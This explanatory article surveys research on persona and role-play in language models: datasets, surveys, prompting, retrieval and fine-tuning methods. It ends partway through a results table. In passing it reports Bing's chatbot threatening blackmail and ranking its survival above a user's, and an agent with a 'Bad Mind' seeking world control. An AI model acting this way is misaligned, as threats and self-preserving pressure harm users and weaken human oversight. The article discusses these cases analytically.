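# Persona and role-playing research in large language models: what the surveys establish about behaviour and risk

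## What personas and role-play mean for language models

In research on large language models, a persona is a described identity: a fictional character, a type of person such as a retired nurse, or one real individual. A model given the description either speaks as that person or tailors its answers to them. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main uses: emotional companions, characters in video games, personal assistants and digital clones of individuals. Some social scientists also use personas as stand-ins for the people they study.

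### How a model comes to speak as someone

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far (the context) and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Developers train the network on a vast collection of human writing until its predictions fit that writing well, which produces a base model. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the calculation again. Because each draw involves chance, the same context can lead to different replies.

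To turn this loop into a conversation, developers put some text in front of the user's first message. Like the opening of a play script, this text sets the scene. It also describes the chatbot's part and often includes a few lines of sample dialogue. The software then alternates the user's messages with the model's continuations and hides the speaker labels. The model receives an unfinished script and computes a plausible next line. If the opening describes a courteous librarian, a plausible next line is one that such a librarian would say.

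In current products, this opening text is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, where developers usually describe a persona. The system prompt changes only the context, so its effect ends when it is removed. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so its effect carries over from one conversation to the next. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding it for replies that human raters or another model prefer. Companies use both methods to create the friendly, helpful assistant that most people know, so in this sense the assistant is also a character, though a heavily trained one.

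A single model can speak as many characters because its training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles, and predicting the next word in them requires some grasp of how very different people talk. A short description is enough to make one kind of speaker much more probable than the rest.

Four terms recur in the literature. A persona is a description of someone, such as "a beekeeper of sixty who has never left her village". In role-playing, the model speaks and acts as the persona. If told to play Hermione Granger, it answers a question about homework as Hermione would. In personalisation, the model adapts its answers to the user's persona. When a user whose profile mentions a vegetarian diet asks for a dinner recipe, the model gives one without meat. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by whether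 the persona belongs to the model, as in role-playing, or to the user. A role-playing agent is a language model, often with memory and tools, that someone has set up to act as a persona. The paper's example is the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023, simulated people who act in a shared social world according to the names, ages and traits in their prompts.

One system can combine role-playing with personalisation. Chen and colleagues describe a philosophy tutor that plays Socrates and adjusts to its pupil over the lessons. The model's persona is Socrates, and the user's persona is the growing record of the pupil's needs and preferences.

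### From PERSONA-CHAT to a one-line instruction

Dialogue researchers introduced personas to give chit-chat programs a stable personality. The programs of the 2010s lacked one because they learned from the conversations of many speakers at once and blended them into a kind of average. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving the program a profile of about five short sentences. Its sample profile describes a vegetarian who likes swimming, has just started a job in advertising design and has a father who used to work for Ford.

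The researchers built a dataset, PERSONA-CHAT, to train and test such programs. Paid online workers wrote 1,155 profiles, and others reworded them so that a program could not succeed merely by matching words. For example, "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a profile and asked them to play that person while getting to know their partner. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances.

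In one test, a model had to pick the true next line of a dialogue from twenty candidates. A model that could look up lines of a profile chose correctly 31.8% of the time with no profile, 50.9% with the speaker's own profile and 35.4% with a reworded version of it, so most of the gain came from words the profile shared with the dialogue. Giving the model the conversation partner's profile, which would now be called personalisation, did not help (29.9%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to most speakers in the dataset talking mainly about themselves.

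Workers also held a hundred dialogues with each program and scored it from 1 to 5. In the strongest pair, the program with a profile scored 3.44 for consistency and 3.50 for engagingness, while the one without scored 3.36 and 3.88. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a persona makes a program more consistent, although not more engaging. The evidence for consistency is weak, since individual scores varied by more than a point and a difference of 0.08 could easily be chance. The profile did make the program easier to recognise. Workers asked which of two profiles belonged to their partner chose correctly 81% of the time when the program used its profile and 59% when it did not.

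Giving a model a persona used to require a purpose-built dataset and model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone could do it by typing a sentence. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to newer models' instruction following, which lets them act on a request to play someone, and in-context learning, which lets them pick up facts and manners of speech from the prompt without further training. Developers still fine-tune models on dialogue when they want a character portrayed thoroughly, but writing the persona into the prompt had become the main approach by the time of Tseng and colleagues' survey.

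### Role-play as a description of what chatbots do

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, produced threats of blackmail and declarations of love. One user reported a reply that ranked the chatbot's survival above his. Shanahan and colleagues wrote their paper, published in *Nature* that November, partly to give people a way to talk about such episodes.

They propose that human-like talk from a chatbot is role-play. The training text contains many rejected lovers and machines that turn on their makers, so when a conversation drifts towards such a scene, the chatbot becomes likely to reply as one of these characters would. Each new message also adds to or overwrites the original description of the chatbot's role. A user can therefore lead the chatbot, knowingly or not, into a role that its designers never intended.

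On this view, people can still use words like "believes" and "wants" if they apply them to the character. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) compares this to the way philosophers treat fiction. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true within the stories, but saying so doesn't commit anyone to believing that he really lived there. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France as world champion. They would say that the model is playing a well-informed person of 2018, and that this person believes France holds the title.

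The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor knows the part beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. They acknowledge that a system that keeps hidden notes could settle on one. In their view, the model similarly supports a range of characters compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

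Shanahan and colleagues conclude that when a chatbot pleads for its survival there is "no-one at home", only a program playing someone who would plead. Their argument supports a slightly weaker claim. It gives a good reason not to treat pleading as evidence of a mind, since the training text would lead one to expect pleading anyway, but it cannot by itself show that no mind is there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes only the weaker claim that human-like dialogue is not sufficient evidence of consciousness, and says that whether an artificial system could be conscious remains open. Shanahan and colleagues also did not think their account made chatbots harmless. A program playing a character bent on survival can still cause real harm, for example by moving money, if it has access to email or a bank account.

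Their account covers base models, and they called the effect of fine-tuning on it "unclear", a caveat that later readers often omit.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether models adopt the beliefs of the characters they play, using ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. The researchers used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity to separate statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. They tested errors that the character would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an ether carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers moved these errors by only 0.05, although the model gave the character's identity 98% of the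 time when asked who it was. When the researchers presented one of the errors as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the model maintained the claim 14% of the time. System prompts also changed what the model wrote but left its representation of truth largely unchanged.

A more thorough method trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The errors still moved by a modest 0.12, but the model now defended them 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even so, "it is only playing a part" seems to describe a persona in a prompt better than one that developers have trained in deeply.

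A philosophical objection challenges the idea of role-play itself. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, direct their argument at the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards chatbot characters as illusions in the user's mind, but it also applies to Shanahan and colleagues. They start from a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a bard. One can predict the game from what the queen wants, but one can predict it just as well from what Roberta wants, which also covers the moments when somebody breaks character. The two players' minds explain everything that adding minds for the queen and the bard would explain, so there is no need to credit the characters with minds of their own.

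Keeling and Street argue that when a language model plays a character, there is no performer behind it whose beliefs and desires could explain what the character says. Several copies of a model, or several different models, may produce successive replies in one conversation, and outside the chat format a trained model behaves much like a plain text predictor. Shanahan and colleagues agree that the underlying system has no beliefs or goals of its own. Without a performer, the most efficient way to predict the conversation is to credit the character itself with beliefs and desires. According to one theory of mind, which Keeling and Street take from Daniel Dennett, being predictable in this way is enough for the character to have them.

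Keeling and Street's conclusion depends heavily on that theory, which they openly assume for the sake of argument. Someone who thinks that a belief must be a particular kind of inner state can accept every step about Roberta and the queen and still reject the conclusion. Keeling and Street also take no position on whether characters are conscious, so their objection does not undermine the warning against inferring consciousness from fluent talk. The dispute is over whether "the character believes it" is a figure of speech. Most persona research doesn't need to settle that question, because an experimenter can measure whether a reply fits the character or harms the user without knowing the answer.

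### What a survey can establish

Since 2024, several surveys have tried to organise this research. Survey writers collect published studies, sort them into categories and summarise the results. Their surveys are good evidence of which questions researchers have taken up and how they use their terms. They are much weaker evidence that a particular finding is true, because survey writers seldom repeat the experiments and don't usually combine the numbers from many studies into one estimate, as medical researchers do in a meta-analysis.

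Tseng and colleagues report that one method of prompting a model to reason like a doctor brings a "striking improvement" in diagnosis, and that models with personas may produce toxic or stereotyped text. They base both claims on the studies they cite and tested neither themselves. A second survey that cites the same experiment adds no new experimental evidence.

Qualifications also get lost when surveys summarise earlier work. Chen and colleagues summarise Shanahan and colleagues' account in one sentence, saying that human-like output comes from role-play and does not indicate consciousness. They omit the restriction to base models, which excludes models given further training, even though they credit such training with enabling models to follow role-playing instructions.

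Surveys also become outdated. A survey from 2024 describes experiments on models that developers have since replaced several times, and the weaknesses it reports may have shrunk, disappeared or changed form. To check a survey's claim, a reader has to find the original study, see which model and personas the researchers used and what they compared them with, and then find out whether anyone has repeated the experiment on newer models.

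## How the surveys divide the field

Four surveys try to cover role-playing with language models as a whole, three from 2024 and one from January 2026. None has a section explaining how its writers searched for papers or which ones they left out, so a reader cannot tell what is missing. Another survey, *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (2025), covers only evaluation, and later studies such as *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) cite it.

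### Four ways of sorting the research

Tseng and colleagues split the field by whether the persona belongs to the model (role-playing) or the user (personalisation). They divide role-playing by setting into software development, games, medicine and the evaluation of other models' output, and personalisation into recommendation, search, education, healthcare and dialogue. Researchers who study role-playing mostly want a model to do better at a task, while those who study personalisation tend to want to satisfy the person using it.

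In *From Persona to Personalization*, Jiangjie Chen and colleagues sort personas by how specific they are. A demographic persona stands for a group, such as mathematicians or baseball fans, and relies on statistical stereotypes the model has already learned. A character persona is a well-known figure, real or fictional, whom developers reconstruct from biographies, novels and films. An individualised persona is a profile of one person that developers build from that person's conversations, preferences and behaviour and update as these change. For each kind, the survey covers where the data come from, how developers build the agent and how researchers evaluate it.

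*The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows the steps of building a role-playing system: data, models and alignment (fitting a model's replies to its role), agent architecture, and evaluation. Its team, led by Nuo Chen, shares no members with Jiangjie Chen's. The survey divides role-playing datasets into two kinds. Persona-based datasets give only thin descriptions, such as a woman born in the 1990s who lives in Beijing and is an Aquarius. Character-based datasets add a particular figure's history, relationships and circumstances. In a dataset built from the Harry Potter novels, for example, Harry should treat Ron and Voldemort differently.

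*Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) divides the field's history into three stages. Early systems used rules and templates, later ones imitated a character's way of talking, and current ones simulate cognition by giving the character a stable personality, a memory and motives for its decisions.

The work does not divide as neatly as this history suggests. Wang and colleagues' example for the first stage is a neural network from 2021 that learned from Dungeons & Dragons dialogue and predicted the next character's line. They say that it went beyond templates, but they give no example of a system that used templates. They also leave out PERSONA-CHAT, which is three years older than that network. Their second stage, style imitation, lasts only about a year, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the 2023 systems that begin the third, cognitive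 stage. They place one of those systems, ChatHaruhi, in the cognitive stage but later describe it as a project in "linguistic imitation".

The term "simulated cognition" also overstates what researchers have measured. In LIFECHOICE, one of the main tests in the survey, a model predicts what a character from a novel would do at a turning point in the story. A model can pick the right option without thinking as the character does. Similarly, in Sturgeon and colleagues' work on historical figures, a model could answer in character while its internal activity still marked the character's errors as false.

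The surveys use different criteria, so they classify the same material differently. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues count an ENFJ, one of the Myers-Briggs personality types, as a demographic persona. Nuo Chen and colleagues put a dataset built on the same personality types under character-based role-playing, alongside Harry Potter. They also classify PERSONA-CHAT as persona-based, the least detailed kind of role-playing. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues list it among datasets of individualised personas, although online workers wrote its profiles for other workers to act out.

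### Cases that strain the categories

Jiangjie Chen and colleagues use their Socrates tutor to show that all three kinds of persona can coexist in one agent. "Ancient Greek philosopher" is the demographic persona, Socrates is the character, and an individualised persona develops through conversation with the pupil. They call the relation between the three "progressive", which suggests that each is a more detailed version of the one before. That fits the first two, which both describe the speaker, but the third largely describes the listener. It may also change the speaker, because a character that learns from its conversations gradually becomes a different Socrates for each pupil. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues mention this effect and say that researchers have hardly studied it.

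The difference matters when the pupil asks about Kant, who lived more than two thousand years after Socrates. Socrates could not have heard of him, so an answer from a model playing Socrates would count as character hallucination. A good tutor would answer anyway. Nuo Chen and colleagues describe a sharper version of this conflict. When a user asks the model to play an enemy, the more helpful the model is, the worse it plays the part. Developers can avoid the conflict by dropping the character. EduChat, a teaching system in Tseng and colleagues' survey, offers Socratic questioning as a teaching method without requiring the model to play Socrates.

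Digital copies of living people pose a different classification problem. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues group them with personal assistants, because developers build both from one individual's data. But a copy of Anna speaks as Anna, which Tseng and colleagues would call role-playing, while her assistant speaks to her, which they would call personalisation. The two also need different tests. In ECHO, an evaluation of copies, people who know the person try to tell the real one from the imitation. For an assistant, it matters more whether it recommends things Anna likes or books the trip she wanted. Fame also affects the classification. A copy of a living film star counts as a character persona, while a copy of the star's neighbour counts as an individualised one, even if developers use the same method for both.

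Tseng and colleagues also treat grading other models' answers as role-playing, since the grading model's prompt tells it to act as an impartial judge. Nuo Chen and colleagues discuss such judges only as a way of measuring role-play. The second approach seems better when the prompt asks only for an impartial judge, because that describes a job and almost nothing about the person doing it. Some evaluation systems use fuller personas, including one cited by Tseng and colleagues that scores summaries from the viewpoints of a critic, a news author and the general public. That system assigns identities because they could change the score.

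In systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, copies of a model act as chief executive, engineer, reviewer and tester, and pass work to one another. Tseng and colleagues treat these roles as role-playing, while Jiangjie Chen and colleagues classify them as demographic personas, where the model is supposed to draw on stereotypes of a group. It is far from clear that a stereotype of testers helps a model find bugs. ChatDev also splits the work into designing, coding, testing and documenting, and MetaGPT makes its agents produce structured documents instead of free text. Either change could improve the code without any job titles. To find out what the titles contribute, researchers would have to remove them and keep the workflow the same.

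A simulated user is a model that plays a customer, patient or pupil so that developers can test another system on it. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026), which concerns personas missing from such simulations, cites much of the role-playing literature. The persona describes a user, which suggests personalisation, but the model speaks as that user, so Tseng and colleagues' definition makes it role-playing. Their question about whose persona it is therefore combines two: whom the persona describes, and who speaks as that person. In ordinary chat the first answer usually settles the second, but with simulated users and digital copies it doesn't, and the category depends on who speaks.

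### Do groups of agents need personas?

Tseng and colleagues describe three kinds of behaviour in agents that work together, taken from the paper on AgentVerse, a framework for building teams of agents. In voluntary behaviour, an agent offers its help, spare time or materials to others without being told to. In conforming behaviour, an agent that has strayed from the team's goal changes course after the others criticise it. In destructive behaviour, agents do something harmful, such as when an agent with a "Bad Mind" sought to control the world.

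None of these definitions involves a persona. An agent with nothing to do can offer to help whether it is labelled "product manager" or "agent 3". A chat model will also often revise its work when an ordinary user criticises it, so revising it for a teammate is little evidence of character. A fair test would compare a team of personas with a team of numbered agents, given the same task, goal and means of communication, and count how often each behaviour occurred. Tseng and colleagues report no such comparison.

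Destructive behaviour has a clearer link to personas. Tseng and colleagues include toxic speech and stereotyping by models with assigned personas in this category, but the two studies they cite for this tested models on their own rather than in groups.

Jiangjie Chen and colleagues cite two experiments that come closer to showing how personas affect groups. In one, researchers made agents either fair or selfish and found that selfish agents could serve the common good as well as their own interests. In the other, unplanned social behaviour emerged as researchers made the agents more varied, added more of them and let them interact more. Of these three changes, only the variety may come from personas. Personas therefore probably influence what a group does, but nothing in these surveys shows that helping or conforming depends on them.

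### Risks and open problems

The surveys differ most in how they treat harm. The table combines their sections on risks with problems they raise elsewhere.

| Topic | Tseng and colleagues | Jiangjie Chen and colleagues | Nuo Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic speech | Yes, including prompts that defeat safety training | Yes | Yes | Not discussed |
| Bias | Stereotypes; recommendations that favour popular items | Bias in reasoning, in politics and in the role itself | Discrimination that models learn from training data | One remark on cultural perspective |
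| Privacy | Leaks of users' personal data | Leaks; identifying people from a few details | Misuse of what users tell a character | Not discussed |
| Effects on people | Unequal access to human tutors; liability in healthcare | Isolation, over-reliance, manipulation of opinion | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Character hallucination | Not listed as a problem | Yes, including knowledge of later events | Yes, including knowledge of later events | Yes, as a matter for evaluation |
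| Memory | User histories too long for the prompt | Finding what matters in long texts | What to compress, retrieve and forget | Drift in long conversations; private and shared memories |
| Evaluation | Few benchmarks; no agreed measure of personality | Model judges that do not know the character | Weak automatic scores, biased model judges, costly human raters | Model judges that prefer fluency to fidelity |
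| Data | Little good personal data | Few characters covered | Doubtful legality of some of the best sources | Copyright; few open datasets |
| Proposed next steps | Frameworks that need no hand-written personas | Better-reasoned decisions, personal assistants, social simulation | Changing relationships, images and sound, lifelong learning | Evolving personalities, joint storytelling, images and sound, neuroscience |

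All three 2024 surveys cover toxic speech, bias and privacy. Only Jiangjie Chen and colleagues discuss at any length how spending a lot of time with a character affects people. They do so under the heading of anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat something as human, which is missing from the list of five risks that opens their chapter.

The newest survey, by Wang and colleagues, covers harm the least. They cite a report from May 2025 that Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, had over 25 million monthly users. They add that adolescents and elderly people living alone especially use it for companionship and emotional support. Yet they have no section on risks and mention ethical and legal dangers only in passing in their conclusion. Someone who read only this survey would learn little about the problems raised in earlier ones, and could mistake the omission for evidence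 that those problems have gone away.

### How carefully the surveys report their sources

Wang and colleagues wrongly credit Ditto, a method in which a model learns role-playing from dialogues it has written itself, to "Chen et al., 2023". In their reference list, that is the paper on the Harry Potter dataset. Lu, Yu and colleagues introduced Ditto in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (2024). Both of the 2024 surveys that discuss Ditto attribute it correctly.

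Wang and colleagues' description of Ditto is unreliable too. They say it keeps a separate folder for each character and builds a "world consensus library" of shared facts, but neither appears in the method that Lu and colleagues describe, which uses profiles from Wikidata and Wikipedia. The survey also rates Ditto "medium to high" for personality consistency, without a figure or a source. Lu and colleagues designed three measures, none of which covers personality consistency. They test whether a judge can recognise the character, whether its facts are right, and whether it turns down questions it should not be able to answer.

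Wang and colleagues' description of CoSER, a large collection of characters from novels, is similarly doubtful. They call it multimodal, meaning that it includes more than text, but they list only characters, plots, motives and actions, all of which text alone could convey. They also say that it draws on Chinese online novels, but the result they quote for the CoSER model, 93.47% on LIFECHOICE, concerns characters from English novels. This doesn't prove an error, since a model could do well in a second language, but both descriptions are worth checking against the CoSER paper before repeating them.

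Wang and colleagues say, without qualification, that ChatHaruhi's data focus on imitating Haruhi Suzumiya, the anime heroine it is named after. But Jiangjie Chen and colleagues say it covers 32 characters, as do Lu and colleagues.

The earlier surveys also contain errors. In their table of datasets, Jiangjie Chen and colleagues credit PersonaHub, a collection of a million invented characters, to the paper on MMRole, a different dataset in the same table. Other discrepancies are harmless. The same table lists 4,002 characters for Ditto, while Lu and colleagues report 4,000 in their summary and 3,902 in their experiments. Adding the 100 separate characters they used for testing to the 3,902 gives 4,002.

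Some of the most interesting claims by Nuo Chen and colleagues rest on their own experience of building products. They report that novels set in invented worlds are valuable training material for role-playing, and that text that improves a general assistant may do little for role-playing. They also say they repeated several published methods of using a model to judge role-play and found them far worse than human experts. This warning is plausible, and people who build these systems may well know things that academics don't. But Chen and colleagues give no figures and don't name the papers, to protect their authors, so readers can't check which methods failed or how badly.

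Some of the agreement between the surveys comes from shared sources. All three 2024 surveys warn that personas can make models more toxic, and all three cite the same 2023 study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT*. Two of them also cite the same paper on how personas bias a model's reasoning.

The surveys often leave disagreements between studies unresolved. Tseng and colleagues report that models given a personality in the prompt usually reflect it accurately on a questionnaire for the Big Five traits, a standard set of personality dimensions. They then report another team's conclusion that changing the prompt is unlikely to alter a model's Myers-Briggs type. Differences in the questionnaires, models or prompts could explain the conflict, but Tseng and colleagues do not try to determine which does. They say they left out a full comparison of evaluation results because researchers use so many tasks and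 measures, even within one area, that a fair standard would be hard to set.

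## How a model is given a character or a user's profile

The surveys disagree about the kinds of persona but largely agree on how developers give one to a model. Jiangjie Chen and colleagues divide the methods into prompting and training. Prompting supplies the persona in the context, while training changes the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Many systems use both, and all of them rely on what the model learned before anyone gave it a persona.

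### Writing the character into the prompt

A character prompt usually combines a description, some sample speech and a few rules. This one sets up an invented lock-keeper:

> You are Ines Carrow, keeper of the top lock on a small English canal in 1911. You are fifty-eight and widowed, and you have never lived anywhere else. You distrust the railway and dote on your mule, Bishop. Ines talks like this: "Lock's open when I've had my tea, and not before." "Bishop's got more sense than the whole Board of Trade." Reply in one to three sentences. You know nothing of events after 1911. If someone mentions one, be puzzled and ask what they mean.

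The description supplies facts about Ines. The two sample lines set her tone, humour and sentence length more precisely than "gruff but kind" would. Chen and colleagues call such samples demonstrations and consider them optional, though important for a vivid and faithful portrayal. The rules set limits that neither the facts nor the samples make clear. A developer can rewrite the character in a minute, and the only extra computation is processing about a hundred more words for each reply.

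This prompt is weak because it leaves so much out. If a user asks for the name of Ines's husband, the model will make one up, and it may make up a different one in a new conversation. With a famous character, the model can fill the gaps from its training text, but that text also contains much that the character could not have known. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, gave ChatGPT a paragraph about Beethoven and asked how to write a quicksort, a standard sorting procedure, in Python. ChatGPT replied that it did not know "this 'Python' you speak of", but then compared arranging notes in a piece of music to arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm.

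### Looking things up in a memory store

A character from a long series of novels comes with far more material than a short prompt can hold. Retrieval lets a system keep the material outside the model and fetch the parts it needs. First, a program cuts the source text into passages, perhaps one per scene. A small network then converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. When the user writes a message, the program converts that too and compares its vector *q* with the vector *m* of each stored passage, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

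similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

The program copies the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model generates its reply from that prompt. If the program also stores each new exchange, the character can refer next week to something the user mentioned today.

ChatHaruhi does this with memories taken from scripts. CHARMAP, a method that accompanied the LIFECHOICE test, selects the parts of a novel relevant to a character's decision. In their January 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues report that CHARMAP made models' decisions markedly more consistent with the characters, but they give no figure.

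Retrieval fails when the passage that matters doesn't resemble the question. Suppose Ines's brother drowned, and the store describes only his funeral. If a user invites her to a regatta, the search will probably miss that passage, which explains why she would refuse. Scenes with several characters raise another difficulty, according to the same survey. If the characters share one store, they start to sound alike, but if each has a separate store, they may disagree about what has happened in their world.

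### Rebuilding a life from an encyclopedia

Fine-tuning stores the character in the model's parameters, but it requires examples of the character speaking and behaving. Chen and colleagues describe three ways to get them: extracting scenes from books and scripts, having a strong model write dialogue, or asking people to play the part, which produces the best dialogue but costs the most.

For Character-LLM, Shao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn Wikipedia articles into scenes. They gave it a passage about one period of a person's life and asked for a list of events that probably happened then, each with a place and a brief background. GPT-3.5 then expanded each event into a short script with speech and actions, along with the private thoughts of the main character only. For example, the article's remark that Beethoven's father taught him harshly became a scene between the two.

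To reduce character hallucination, the researchers also wrote "protective" scenes, in which someone presses the character about a subject the character wouldn't know and the character responds with confusion. Fewer than 100 of these scenes per character were enough for the model trained to play Beethoven to reply that he did not understand the request for a quicksort, while a version trained without them answered it.

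Shao and colleagues applied the method to nine figures, among them Cleopatra, Isaac Newton and Lord Voldemort. Each figure had between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes, totalling about 750,000 words on average. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, for each one. Training took little computing, about an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. Storage is more demanding, because each new character needs another copy of the model, which fills about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

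In interviews of more than 100 questions per character, the trained models beat two prompted models of the same size on personality, memory, avoiding hallucination and stability. They scored about as well as ChatGPT, but did worse at reflecting the character's values. GPT-3.5 gave all these scores, but it had also written the training scenes and was the ChatGPT model being compared, so the result needs an independent judge.

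One of the paper's examples contains an error that such a judge might find. When asked about his parents, the model trained to play Beethoven describes a father who beat him for mistakes, and Shao and colleagues praise the answer as closer to that of an actual human. But the answer also describes his mother supporting him during his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. The method is prone to such errors because GPT-3.5 has to invent details to turn a line of biography into a scene.

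### Letting the model write its own training data

Ditto also takes its facts from an encyclopedia, but it aims to teach one model to play anybody. It avoids training on a stronger model's answers. Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a weak model trained on GPT-4's answers learns their style but not their accuracy.

The method starts by pairing characters at random and giving the model both profiles. The model writes questions that one character could answer and the other couldn't. Alice, for instance, should be able to answer a question about the Cheshire Cat but not one about *Family Guy*. The model then answers the questions in character using the relevant profile, so the task resembles reading comprehension. Finally, the researchers replace the profile with a line such as "You are Edward III of England" and fine-tune the model on its own answers, so that it learns to give them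 without the profile.

The notes improve the training data. Answers the smallest model wrote with the profile scored 4.40 out of 10 for knowledge, compared with 3.77 for those it wrote without it.

The training set covered 3,902 characters in 36,164 turns of English and Chinese dialogue. Lu and colleagues applied the method to four sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and tested them on 100 other characters. When the largest, with 72 billion parameters, played a character, a model judge picked the right one from four candidates 90% of the time, up from 54% before training. Its knowledge score rose from 4.92 to 6.64, still below GPT-4's 7.62. It correctly handled 82% of questions outside the character's knowledge, up from 67%.

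These gains are probably larger than what Ditto would add to an ordinary chat model. The baseline models were special versions of Qwen with no role-play training, whereas the versions Alibaba released had some.

A further experiment fine-tuned each of the four models on dialogue written by each of the four. Training made models easier to recognise as the character, even when a weaker model had written the examples. But the smallest model gained very little knowledge from the largest one's dialogue, while the largest, trained on the smallest one's dialogue, roughly matched the knowledge of a mid-sized model trained on its own. Fine-tuning easily teaches a manner of speaking, but most of the facts have to be in the network already. A developer who wants a well-informed Edward III should therefore start with a better base model before improving the dialogue.

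For the same reason, Ditto would do little for Ines Carrow, whose life appears in no model's training text, so her facts have to be in the prompt or in a store. People who checked 400 of the generated training questions also found noticeable errors, even in those from the largest model. For example, some questions that the character was meant to be unable to answer were ones it could have answered. Lu and colleagues also warn that their role-play models may have only minimal safety training.

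### Scenes from novels

Encyclopedias record what happened to people but seldom how they talked. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fiction, with material on 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books.

A line from a novel can be hard to interpret without its background. "You knew, then" might express relief or begin a quarrel. Chen and colleagues gave this as a reason why extracted scenes were less suitable for training. CoSER includes the setting of each conversation, summaries of the plot, and profiles of the characters with their earlier experiences. The dialogue contains actions and private thoughts as well as speech, so a model can learn that a character says one thing while wanting another.

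CoSER's training follows the acting idea of "given circumstances": the model receives the situation and the characters' motives, then plays the scene. In CoSER's test, another model describes changes in the surroundings, such as a murmuring crowd, and a model judge acting as a literary critic looks for flaws. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), which uses this test, reports that the CoSER team also checked the judge against human raters. The judge and the raters both ranked CoSER-70B, the larger of the project's models, first, and its win rate among the human raters was 86.9%.

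These accounts support the doubts about the January 2026 survey's description of the dataset. The contents listed in *CoSER* are all text, and the sample scene in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* comes from *Pride and Prejudice*.

Training on authentic scenes has not made the models good at sustaining one. *ACTOR* (2026) compares two small language models on a scene in which characters should discuss an architectural model of a dome. In the untuned Qwen model's version, Tommaso addresses himself by name, and then both characters repeat nearly the same handshake. CoSER-8B's version avoids the repetition and includes a question about the dome's shape, but the talk soon turns into general reassurance. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often conversations drift like this.

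### Rewarding several qualities at once

Fine-tuning on dialogue teaches a model to reproduce examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Role-play is hard to score because the qualities of a good reply can conflict. For example, a long reply in bullet points may score well for knowledge but sound nothing like the character.

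Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, published that December, address this conflict. They start from a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same message and compares each reply's score *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Replies with a positive *A*ᵢ become more likely and the others less likely. However, if *r*ᵢ averages three marks, replies with marks of (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) get the same score, so the algorithm treats them identically even though only the last fails on the first quality.

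MOA gives extra weight to whichever quality is currently improving fastest. For each quality *d*, it fits a straight line to the average marks from recent training steps and calculates *u*_d, the amount by which the latest average exceeds the line's prediction. The weights are

*w*_d = exp(β*u*_d) / Σⱼ exp(β*u*ⱼ)

where a larger β concentrates more weight on the leader. Liao and colleagues reason that a quality on the rise is the easiest one to improve at that moment. The algorithm then discards conflicting replies. If style is the leading quality, it keeps the largest set in which a higher mark for style always goes with a higher weighted total, and learns nothing from the rest. This stops a stylistically poor reply from being reinforced because it was full of facts.

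MOA also has the model write out the character's feelings, knowledge and goals before replying, and adds some replies from a stronger commercial model to each group.

The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 310,000 examples from two role-play datasets, RoleMRC and OpenCharacter. They then used another 20,000 for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring basic dialogue, style and knowledge of the persona. The table gives average scores on two tests that also use language models as judges.

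| Model | PersonaGym (out of 5) | RoleMRC (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 4.58 | 0.57 |
| with plain GRPO | 4.34 | 0.59 |
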